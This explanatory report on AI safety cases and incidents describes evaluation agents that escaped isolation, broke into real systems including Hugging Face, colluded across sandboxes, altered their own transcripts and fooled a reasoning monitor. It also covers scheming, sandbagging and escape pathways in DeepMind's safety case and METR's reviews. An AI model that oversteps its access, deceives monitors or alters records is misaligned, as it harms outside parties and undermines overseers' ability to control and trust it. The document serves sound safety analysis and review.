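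The search for incidents also had a gap. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The investigators were trying to find cases where Anthropic was wrong about internet access, but they had relied on its beliefs about that access to choose which transcripts to scan.

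Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence, but four incidents are a small sample for testing a search. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

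Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about strong evidence that the systems were real. It regretted making strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Both accounts can be right, because the incidents required both an open connection and a model that would use it. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

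It now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. Testers should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, while the statement about access would be false.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

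The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. Both kinds of isolation failed, and agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), staff from METR and Redwood Research report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

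Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent works, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service. Many sandboxes shared that service, so it also connected agents that were meant to work alone. Testing sandboxes one at a time would not necessarily show whether agents in different sandboxes could reach each other.

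OpenAI missed several opportunities to discover this. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the shared service failed under heavy agent activity, and security staff repaired it, but their leaders didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. OpenAI restarted the evaluations. A security alert on July 19 led to the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity, and the next day OpenAI connected it to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already announced.

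OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. Anthropic made a similar omission and later wrote of its security work, "What this work missed was evaluations". An exercise with a fictional target looks harmless, so both companies put less protection around some of the agents with the fewest safeguards.

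OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### An assumption that had gone out of date

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a related incident the same month, but it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organizations, and in the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

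AISI had given the agents access so they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against outsiders. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. As with Ariane 5, an assumption that held for one system failed when reused for a more powerful one.

Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Under that rule, the argument for safety no longer depends on the model behaving well, though good behavior is still an extra protection.

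### How far case reports can take us

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of gap occurs. The Ariane 5 failure shows that a component with a good record on one system can be unsafe on the next. The Nimrod accident shows that a listed hazard can still destroy an aircraft.

We can't use these cases to estimate how common such gaps are, because they were selected for having a missing condition and a bad outcome. Other standard examples, such as the software failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, were selected the same way. Many safety arguments may have equally large gaps that never led to harm. Harm that nobody notices also goes unreported. Anthropic's fourth incident went undetected for about seven months, and the company might not have looked for any of its incidents if OpenAI had said nothing.

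Counting runs doesn't solve the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 are runs in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, so we can't tell from that figure how many had it. AISI's ten runs in 122 all come from one exercise, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

Investigators of an AI incident, unlike those of a plane crash, can restart the model from the middle of a run and see what else it might have done. In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, which Anthropic saw as a possible sign of progress. When researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,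 compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These figures estimate how often a model misbehaves once the isolation has failed in a particular way, but not how often the isolation fails.

The records may be unreliable. OpenAI's agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined. The alterations METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out others. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which it described as often unreliable. Companies choose whether to give METR access, and it acknowledges that worry about discouraging them influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

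Investigators can sometimes partly test whether a particular method could have caught the problem. After the Ariane accident, engineers reproduced the failure by feeding the real flight path into the navigation software. A test with that flight path would therefore have exposed the fault, but this doesn't show which method of review would have led anyone to run it.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on its three original incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught the incidents reliably. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation convinced the monitor too. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make a monitor better at recognizing this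 type of behavior. A fair test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen, and would count false alarms.

### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how the event had turned out and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People who had been given an outcome rated it more likely, found different details relevant, and were mostly unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

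Readers of accident reports are in the same position. Hazard H73 now looks like an obvious danger, but at the time it was one of many hazards that BAE Systems had left open. One way to reduce the bias is to separate criticisms that depend on knowing the outcome from those a reviewer could have made without knowing it.

| Case | What nobody could be expected to know | What a reviewer could have asked beforehand |
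|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | H73 would be the hazard that caused a fire | Why are 40% of the hazards still open? |
| Ariane 5 | This one value would become too large | Has anyone tested the units on the new flight path? |
| 737 MAX | The sensor would fail on these two flights | What else will the pilots see and hear if it fails? |
| Anthropic | This partner's exercises were online | Who has checked that the environment is sealed? |
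| OpenAI | The agents would find these particular flaws | Why do the monitors not cover evaluations? |

The questions in the last column are fairer, but we still chose them knowing the answers. A reviewer in 2004 or 2018 could have asked hundreds of equally sensible-sounding questions, most of which would have uncovered no problem. Hindsight affects the first question about the Nimrod least, because an unfinished hazard assessment is a reason to withhold approval whichever hazard turns out to matter.

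Warnings recorded before a failure are stronger evidence than questions written afterwards. Boeing had its test pilot's slow response, and OpenAI had its team's observations from late May. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to a faster response. To judge how badly an organization erred in not acting on a warning, we would also need to know how many similar warnings it received that no failure followed.

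## AI safety cases, and an outside review of one

If a developer publishes its safety case, outsiders can look for missing conditions before anything goes wrong. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and six reviewers later spent three months examining the safety case.

### Four kinds of argument

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and others wrote one of the first guides to safety cases for advanced AI. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into the same four kinds that Buhl and colleagues allow, and called them inability, control, trustworthiness and deference (to AI advisers that have earned people's trust).

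To make an inability argument, a developer names the capabilities that a catastrophe would require and then tests whether the model has them. This is the simplest kind of safety argument because it doesn't depend on the system's aims, but it can go out of date quickly because developers are always trying to make their systems more capable.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts how the UK AI Security Institute built templates on this scheme. One template argues that a model lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack, and another sketches an argument from control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written safety cases into their safety policies.

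### Arguing from tests of a finished model

Clymer and others justified safety cases partly by noting that six British industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record matters only if AI developers also adopt those industries' techniques, and they find that AI safety cases depart from many of the most basic ones.

Their main complaint is that a typical AI safety case begins when the model is finished. The developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, finds none that matter, and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is one step among many. Safety engineers would begin by identifying hazards, then assess each one, decide how to control it and set an acceptable level of risk. A developer who skips this work will tend to argue only about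 hazards that already have a test.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how the institute's cyberattack template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template rests this claim directly on test evidence, with no argument in between, so an author who follows it has no place to write down what else must be true for the claim to hold.

Engineers know which design decisions keep an engine from breaking apart, but nobody can reliably predict from a training plan what a large model will do. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product. They should still list hazards first, which they can do without knowing how training works.

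The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts safety cases for a different reason. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that they have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues treat him as an ally because they want a safety case to bring together evidence about risk throughout development. But starting earlier would not fully answer him, because a team that begins its safety case on the first day of a project may still be arguing for the conclusion it wants, which also worried Leveson.

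### DeepMind's argument

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and others at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out its two premises, which can be called the necessity premise and the inability premise:

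- **Necessity premise:** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- **Inability premise:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
- **Conclusion:** Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running.

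Let H be severe harm, T the required stealth and A the required awareness. The argument is then

H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

therefore not H

The necessity premise is that H can be true only if T and A are both true. If either T or A is false, H is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Under the necessity premise, severe harm requires both capabilities, so lacking either one is sufficient to prevent it. This makes the necessity premise the completeness premise of this safety case, and testing the model's capabilities can't show whether that premise is true.

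DeepMind supported the stealth half by comparing AI systems to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the awareness half, DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus. The reviewers found that one of them, by Ngo and others, also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

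The comparison with employees makes this less of an inability argument than it appears. A model needs more stealth when people watch it more closely, so the conclusion relies on DeepMind's oversight as well as the model's limits.

### The tests and their scores

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives the results. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following company rules. It can raise its score by cheating, but only if an overseer doesn't notice. In most of the awareness challenges, it has to infer that it can't finish a task without changing a setting.

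| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 5 | 11 |
| Challenges solved | 2 | 2 |
| Highest success rate | About 44% | 42% |
| Weakest results | Low success rates on 3 challenges | No success in 50 attempts on 8 challenges |

The model did about as well as people on the two stealth challenges it solved. DeepMind concluded that it was not good enough at both stealth and situational awareness to reach the company's level of concern. At that level, a model might seriously undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions.

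By the rule for runs without a failure, zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. That would be low for a single attempt, but a widely used model gets many attempts. DeepMind ran these tests on a preview version from March 2025 and applied the conclusion to versions released up to June, which assumes the later versions were not much more capable.

Elsewhere, *Gemini 2.5* limits what it concludes from a failed test. Poor results on one set of hacking exercises are evidence that the model can't carry out a whole attack by itself, but not that it would be useless to a human attacker, who might need help only with stages the exercises don't cover. The summary of all the tests draws a less cautious conclusion, that the model reached no critical level in any of four risk areas and is "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". This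 follows only if those four areas include every likely route to severe harm. The month before DeepMind published its safety case, Shah and colleagues at the same company had named mistakes, and structural risks among many people or systems, as two more sources of risk.

### How the reviewers worked

Stephen Barrett led the review, which appeared in April 2026. Six people each gave it about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, and one of them was Robin Bloomfield, who helped invent it, so this was not an independent test of the method. DeepMind explained beforehand what its top claim meant and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. (METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.)

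Each of the six reviewers first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked every step, drew a model of the system, listed ways it could cause harm, and wrote three countercases. Many of the final objections were already in the pooled notes from the first reading, so it is hard to tell how much the method added to what six careful readers would find on their own, though it did make them specify which step each doubt applied to. The team didn't publish the reviewers' separate lists, so nobody can use the overlap between them to estimate what all six missed.

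One of the main findings was that the argument does not fully support the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument is about scheming, but a misaligned model could also do harm by openly pursuing the wrong goal.

The claim's terms were vague too. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or injures thousands. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether "the model" included the tools and software around it.

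### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The stealth half of the necessity premise relies on a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and gave two main ones:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
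- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both cases, someone had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the change passed the usual checks without any need for stealth.

Knight's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's did count as severe, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

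DeepMind could answer that both were accidents and that its argument was about deliberate, hidden sabotage. The CrowdStrike case is weaker evidence against that narrower claim, but it is still relevant, because DeepMind assumed that ordinary checks can stop everyone except the most skilled, and here they failed to stop an honest mistake.

The reviewers mention a third case only in passing, although it may be the most relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorized positions that one of its traders had hidden. He worked under ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above the threshold. DeepMind could say that he must have been exceptionally good at concealment, but it would need some way to measure that skill other than by the result. Otherwise anyone who succeeded would count as a top performer, and no case could refute the premise.

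### One component out of eleven

DeepMind had not supplied a description of the system its argument was about, so the reviewers made one. Their description lists eleven components: the language model, the software that runs it as an agent, the material in its prompt, its memory, its tools, the access rules, the monitors, the logs, the procedure for responding to incidents, the people who assign its work, and the people who review it.

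The reviewers say DeepMind tested only the language model. This slightly overstates the problem, since *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model ran inside software that helped it reason and plan. But neither document shows that this software resembled what Google's employees use.

The difference matters because other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that can't infer where it is running might get this information from its prompt, or accumulate it in memory over many sessions. The tests mostly covered single sessions, so they would miss that accumulation.

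The reviewers then used Assurance 2.0's test for evidence to judge how strongly the results supported each claim.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth challenges reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on them | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness challenges | Moderate |
| A model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
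| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The inability premise depends on claims that the model lacks certain abilities, and the support for those claims is weak. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness challenges test the same ability, noticing that a setting has to change, so there are only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it uses tools poorly or stops too early, rather than because it lacks the ability being tested. Two of the five stealth challenges gave real support to DeepMind's claim. Two others, on which the model did about as well as people, were weak evidence against it.

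A model without situational awareness will fail a test for it, but a model with enough of it may recognize the test and deliberately get the same low score, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this problem, but the reviewers found no measure in the safety case to deal with it.

These ratings are judgments, and the reviewers declined to turn them into numbers. The two people who produced the ratings found the exercise a valuable way to think about the evidence, but said its outputs were not directly useful.

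### Would it help to require that both capabilities be absent?

The reviewers pointed out that a model with only one of the two capabilities might still cause severe harm. For example, a model with no situational awareness might receive the information it needs from its surroundings. Their remedy was to replace "or" with "and" in the inability premise, so that DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks stealth and also lacks situational awareness:

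not T, and not A

This version needs a weaker necessity premise. DeepMind would no longer have to show that severe harm requires both capabilities, only that it requires at least one:

H → (T or A)

The revised version needs a more demanding inability premise. Suppose we are 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two doubts are independent. We can then be 99% sure that it lacks at least one, but only 81% sure that it lacks both. In practice the original version's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because the same weakness, such as sandbagging, could undermine both sets of tests.

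The remedy helps with some pathways to harm but not with others.

| What the pathway requires | Blocked if the model lacks at least one capability? | Blocked if it lacks both? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and awareness | Yes | Yes |
| Stealth only | Only if stealth is the one it lacks | Yes |
| Awareness only | Only if awareness is the one it lacks | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The reviewers themselves described pathways that require neither stealth nor awareness. In one, staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a serious fault. In another, a coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service, the automated checks pass, and a human reviewer approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. The service then fails under normal variations in traffic, and so do the payment processors, airlines and hospitals that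 depend on it. This is the same kind of failure as the retailer's outage, on a much larger scale. The agent only needs to be able to write code, so better tests of stealth and awareness would not prevent it.

Another of their scenarios begins with a test environment that has internet access by mistake. Three months after the review appeared, Anthropic disclosed that this had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. The harm was far from severe, and one match among many imagined scenarios is weak evidence that the reviewers' method predicts incidents. The incidents also cast doubt on the necessity premise, because Claude models broke into real systems while saying they believed they were in a simulation. If they did believe this, poor situational awareness made harm more likely.

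The review separately addresses pathways that require neither capability, recommending that DeepMind either limit the top claim to scheming or add arguments about the other pathways. If DeepMind limits the claim, replacing "or" with "and" works much better. Scheming is covert by definition, so it always requires some stealth, and the table's last row no longer matters. The remaining dispute is how much stealth scheming requires and whether the tests would detect that much.

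### What DeepMind could say in reply

DeepMind's best defense is that it meant its top claim to cover only harm caused by scheming. Its paper repeatedly refers to severe harm "via scheming", and a fair reader could take the top claim as shorthand for that. But after DeepMind's explanation, the reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional. They thought DeepMind was assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they were right, CrowdStrike is a direct counterexample to what DeepMind meant.

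The reviewers list 20 doubts about the argument and mark ten as ones DeepMind had already noted. Sorting all 20 by the step they challenge shows where the reviewers added new ones.

| What the doubt is about | Noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The breadth of the top claim | 0 | 1 |
| Whether severe harm requires both capabilities, or basic awareness in particular | 0 | 5 |
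| Whether oversight works on AI as it does on employees | 5 | 1 |
| The tests and their scores | 5 | 3 |

DeepMind noted that an AI system might act too fast for its overseers, that economic pressure might weaken oversight, and that its figures for human performance were few and noisy. These are serious admissions, and several are reasons to think less stealth would be enough. Five of the reviewers' ten doubts concerned the awareness half of the necessity premise or the breadth of the conclusion, but none of DeepMind's ten did.

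Assurance 2.0 also requires doubts to be refuted or knowingly accepted, not just listed. DeepMind wrote that its safety case would hold for the near future despite the doubts, but it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind was only sketching such an argument. They also praised it for being more explicit about its structure and weaknesses than most of what AI companies publish, and they could review it only because DeepMind had made it public.

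In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave no explicit rule for how much risk to accept. But version 3.1, from April 2026, still has a capability level named after stealth and situational awareness, so Google DeepMind continues to track both.

### A rebuilt case for an imaginary company

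In August 2026 Barrett and Bloomfield, with four new colleagues, published *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, an attempt to use DeepMind's argument as one part of a larger safety case. They imagine a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

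DeepMind's argument was of little use to a customer like RobotCorp, which would be buying the model without the oversight that DeepMind relied on. RobotCorp also can't tolerate anything close to a $1 billion loss. It counts a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one injury as unacceptable, and wants the chance of such harm from three months' use of the agent to stay below 1 in 10,000. The new case divides that risk among three sources.

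| Source of harm | Share of the permitted risk | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

Three quarters of the permitted risk therefore depends on safety cases outside the project's scope, including the one that would cover an accident like the retailer's.

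Every harm either involves human malice or doesn't, so dividing harms this way leaves nothing out. Dividing the harms without human malice into scheming and mistakes is less secure. The case defines scheming as covert, so an agent that openly pursues a harmful goal is not scheming, and calling its behavior a mistake would be a stretch. The authors do state the premise that every scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and they note that nobody has yet tested it on scenarios with mixed causes.

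The scheming branch separates harm through the robots' software from harm to RobotCorp's own systems. Barrett and colleagues assign the entire 1 in 40,000 to the software, which leaves nothing for the company's systems, though they say they have not settled the shares. To argue that harm through the software stays below its limit, they combine DeepMind's inability argument, physical limits on the robots that work whatever the code does, and checks on the agent's code before it enters the product.

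They examined the assumption that harm from scheming always requires both stealth and situational awareness, found that nobody had shown it to be true, and recorded this as a defeater. Of the 18 defeaters in their table, 11 concern the inability argument, which they expect to remove from the next version. They also think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, and cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

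The reviewers dropped DeepMind's assumption that oversight works on AI as it does on people, because it was too vague for any measurement to refute. They replaced it with a claim that testers could disprove: the checks on code will catch at least a stated share of the deliberately harmful changes that testers plant. They also wrote that four properties of those checks are "jointly sufficient" for this claim to hold, as long as no two of them can fail for the same reason. It is not yet known whether this is true.

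Comparing the case with British government guidance on human insiders revealed further gaps. The authors had not considered that an agent might influence employees. They had also left the possibility that an agent might help a malicious outsider to the case on malice, which was unwritten. They did not have time to follow up on these gaps.

All eight items of evidence for the code checks, including the planted-fault tests, are still marked "to be gathered", and the target share has no number yet. So Barrett and colleagues changed the decision their safety case was meant to support. RobotCorp's managers would now decide only whether to keep paying for the controls and for the evidence needed to decide later whether to deploy the agent.

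## Company risk reports and their outside reviews

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from a published paper, while Anthropic has let METR read unpublished material about Anthropic's models. METR, the evaluator that investigated OpenAI's July incident, rates each main step of Anthropic's arguments, so readers can see which steps it doubts. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR accepted a premise about the model and the conclusion about risk, but not the inference from that premise to the conclusion.

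### From required safeguards to argued risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally listed safeguards for each AI Safety Level (ASL). When a model reached a level's capability threshold, the company had to have that level's safeguards in place. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls such promises "if-then commitments". They protect people only if each level's safeguards are enough for the models at that level.

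Version 3.0 of the policy, from early 2026, gives more weight to risk reports, in which Anthropic makes its case for how large the risk from its current models is. Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) under this version and expected to write a new one every three to six months.

A report that argues for its conclusions can reveal a failure that would not show up in a list of safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and a list of safeguards could have included the filters throughout that time.

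The weakness of the new approach is that the company writes the argument, judges it, and can reword the thresholds. By August, Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological weapons. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer them to honor their thresholds, because a company in a hurry to release a model can easily find reasons why crossing a threshold shouldn't count.

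### A checklist for the 2025 pilot

In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging something in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sample data from alignment tests. It also interviewed Anthropic employees.

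Early on, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected to be "load-bearing", meaning that its assessment depended on them. It could not publish the answers, but it listed the subjects on which it asked for more detail:

- how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate
- a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic did about it
- how much more computing power had gone into this model than into earlier ones
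- how far training might have affected what the model writes when it reasons
- whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report or the documents behind it

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff would probably notice a harmful plan. This argument depends on the assumption that training had not rewarded the model for reasoning that looked good. If it had, innocent-looking written reasoning would be much weaker evidence. In Pollock's terms, such a reward would be an undercutting defeater, and a reviewer who saw only the test results could not find it.

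The checklist covers only the assumptions METR thought of, and METR had to take some of the answers on trust. After receiving the answers, METR still thought Opus 4 could in theory do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, though it considered this unlikely and didn't think it led to significant risk.

The review probably improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

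Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4, such as that it was unreliable at very complex tasks. Anthropic (2025) did not consider these claims "sufficient on their own", so it also examined nine pathways to catastrophe. METR accepted the premise that the list was complete. It agreed that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall, and rated the reasoning for this step "sufficient". By August 2026 the list had eight pathways, because Anthropic had dropped the one about leaks that sabotage the developer. The shorter list may still be complete, for example if another pathway now covers leaks. But in 2025 METR was assessing the longer list and a less capable model.

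### "Sufficient" in February 2026

One section of the February report covers the risk from automated research and development (R&D). AI systems that can do research by themselves could advance AI, or technologies such as weapons, too fast for people to control.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields. It wrote that this was "sufficient to consider the risks from this threat model low for the time being".

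METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in April 2026, rates five claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is sufficient to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
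| This would still hold if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about what the model can't do, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Agree |

To see what the sufficiency step leaves out, let H be a catastrophe from automated research, and let F mean that the model can fully automate AI research. Anthropic argued from "not F" to "not H", which requires

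H → F

Let G mean that the model can fully automate research in at least one dangerous field, whether AI or another. The step then divides into two links:

H → G and G → F

METR found a missing condition in each link.

| Link | What it assumes | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| H → G | Only full automation of a field could lead to catastrophe | AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, with similar risks, while people still do part of the work |
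| G → F | AI research is automated no later than any other dangerous field | This is probably true, but Anthropic should have argued for it |

In METR's example for the first link, AI systems do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results, while people choose only the research direction. Progress could then become much faster even though F is false.

For the second link, METR suggested comparing AI systems with human experts in each field, or running trials of how much AI helps them. METR did not investigate this link in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

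The links are written here as guarantees, but Anthropic only needed exceptions to be very unlikely and to explain why. Anthropic's wording supported only "low" risk, while METR summarizes the section's conclusion as "very low".

### Sixteen employees

Even the premise that METR accepted had weak support in the report. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

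The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. This is reasonable to ask because a model that can't do an entry-level researcher's job can't automate all of AI research. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 45%, and asking 1,000 employees would not have fixed this. METR therefore rated the answer options a significant issue and the small sample a minor one. It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

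Five employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of them believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate count was fifteen employees below 50% and one unknown. In the updated version of its review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its conclusion.

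The follow-up could also bias the results, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would have missed it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. It stated that the results would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, because its own randomized trials had made it skeptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

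### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, in months of public use, no one had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field.

Evidence from public use depends less on both missing conditions. It covers other fields directly, so it doesn't depend on AI research being automated first. It would also probably reveal substantial automation short of full automation. But it is weaker evidence of how much the model speeds up work inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't observe.

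Most of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of harmless use can support a judgment in April that the model was safe, but they could not have informed the decision to release it. In its summary, METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

An argument can reach a true conclusion and still be unsafe to reuse. Anthropic could have written the same sentence about its next model, and the sentence would have been equally persuasive whether or not that model was speeding up AI research.

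### The eight claims in the August report

The August report is 186 pages long and covers models Anthropic had by July 15. It addresses automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. The most capable model it covers is Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release.

For misalignment, Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts:

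total risk = risk through the listed pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately

The eight listed pathways include undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code or training data to help future models, escaping the company's control, and influencing other AI developers or governments.

Anthropic then breaks down the listed risk by type of misalignment. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. It is pervasive if it appears over a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each type is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

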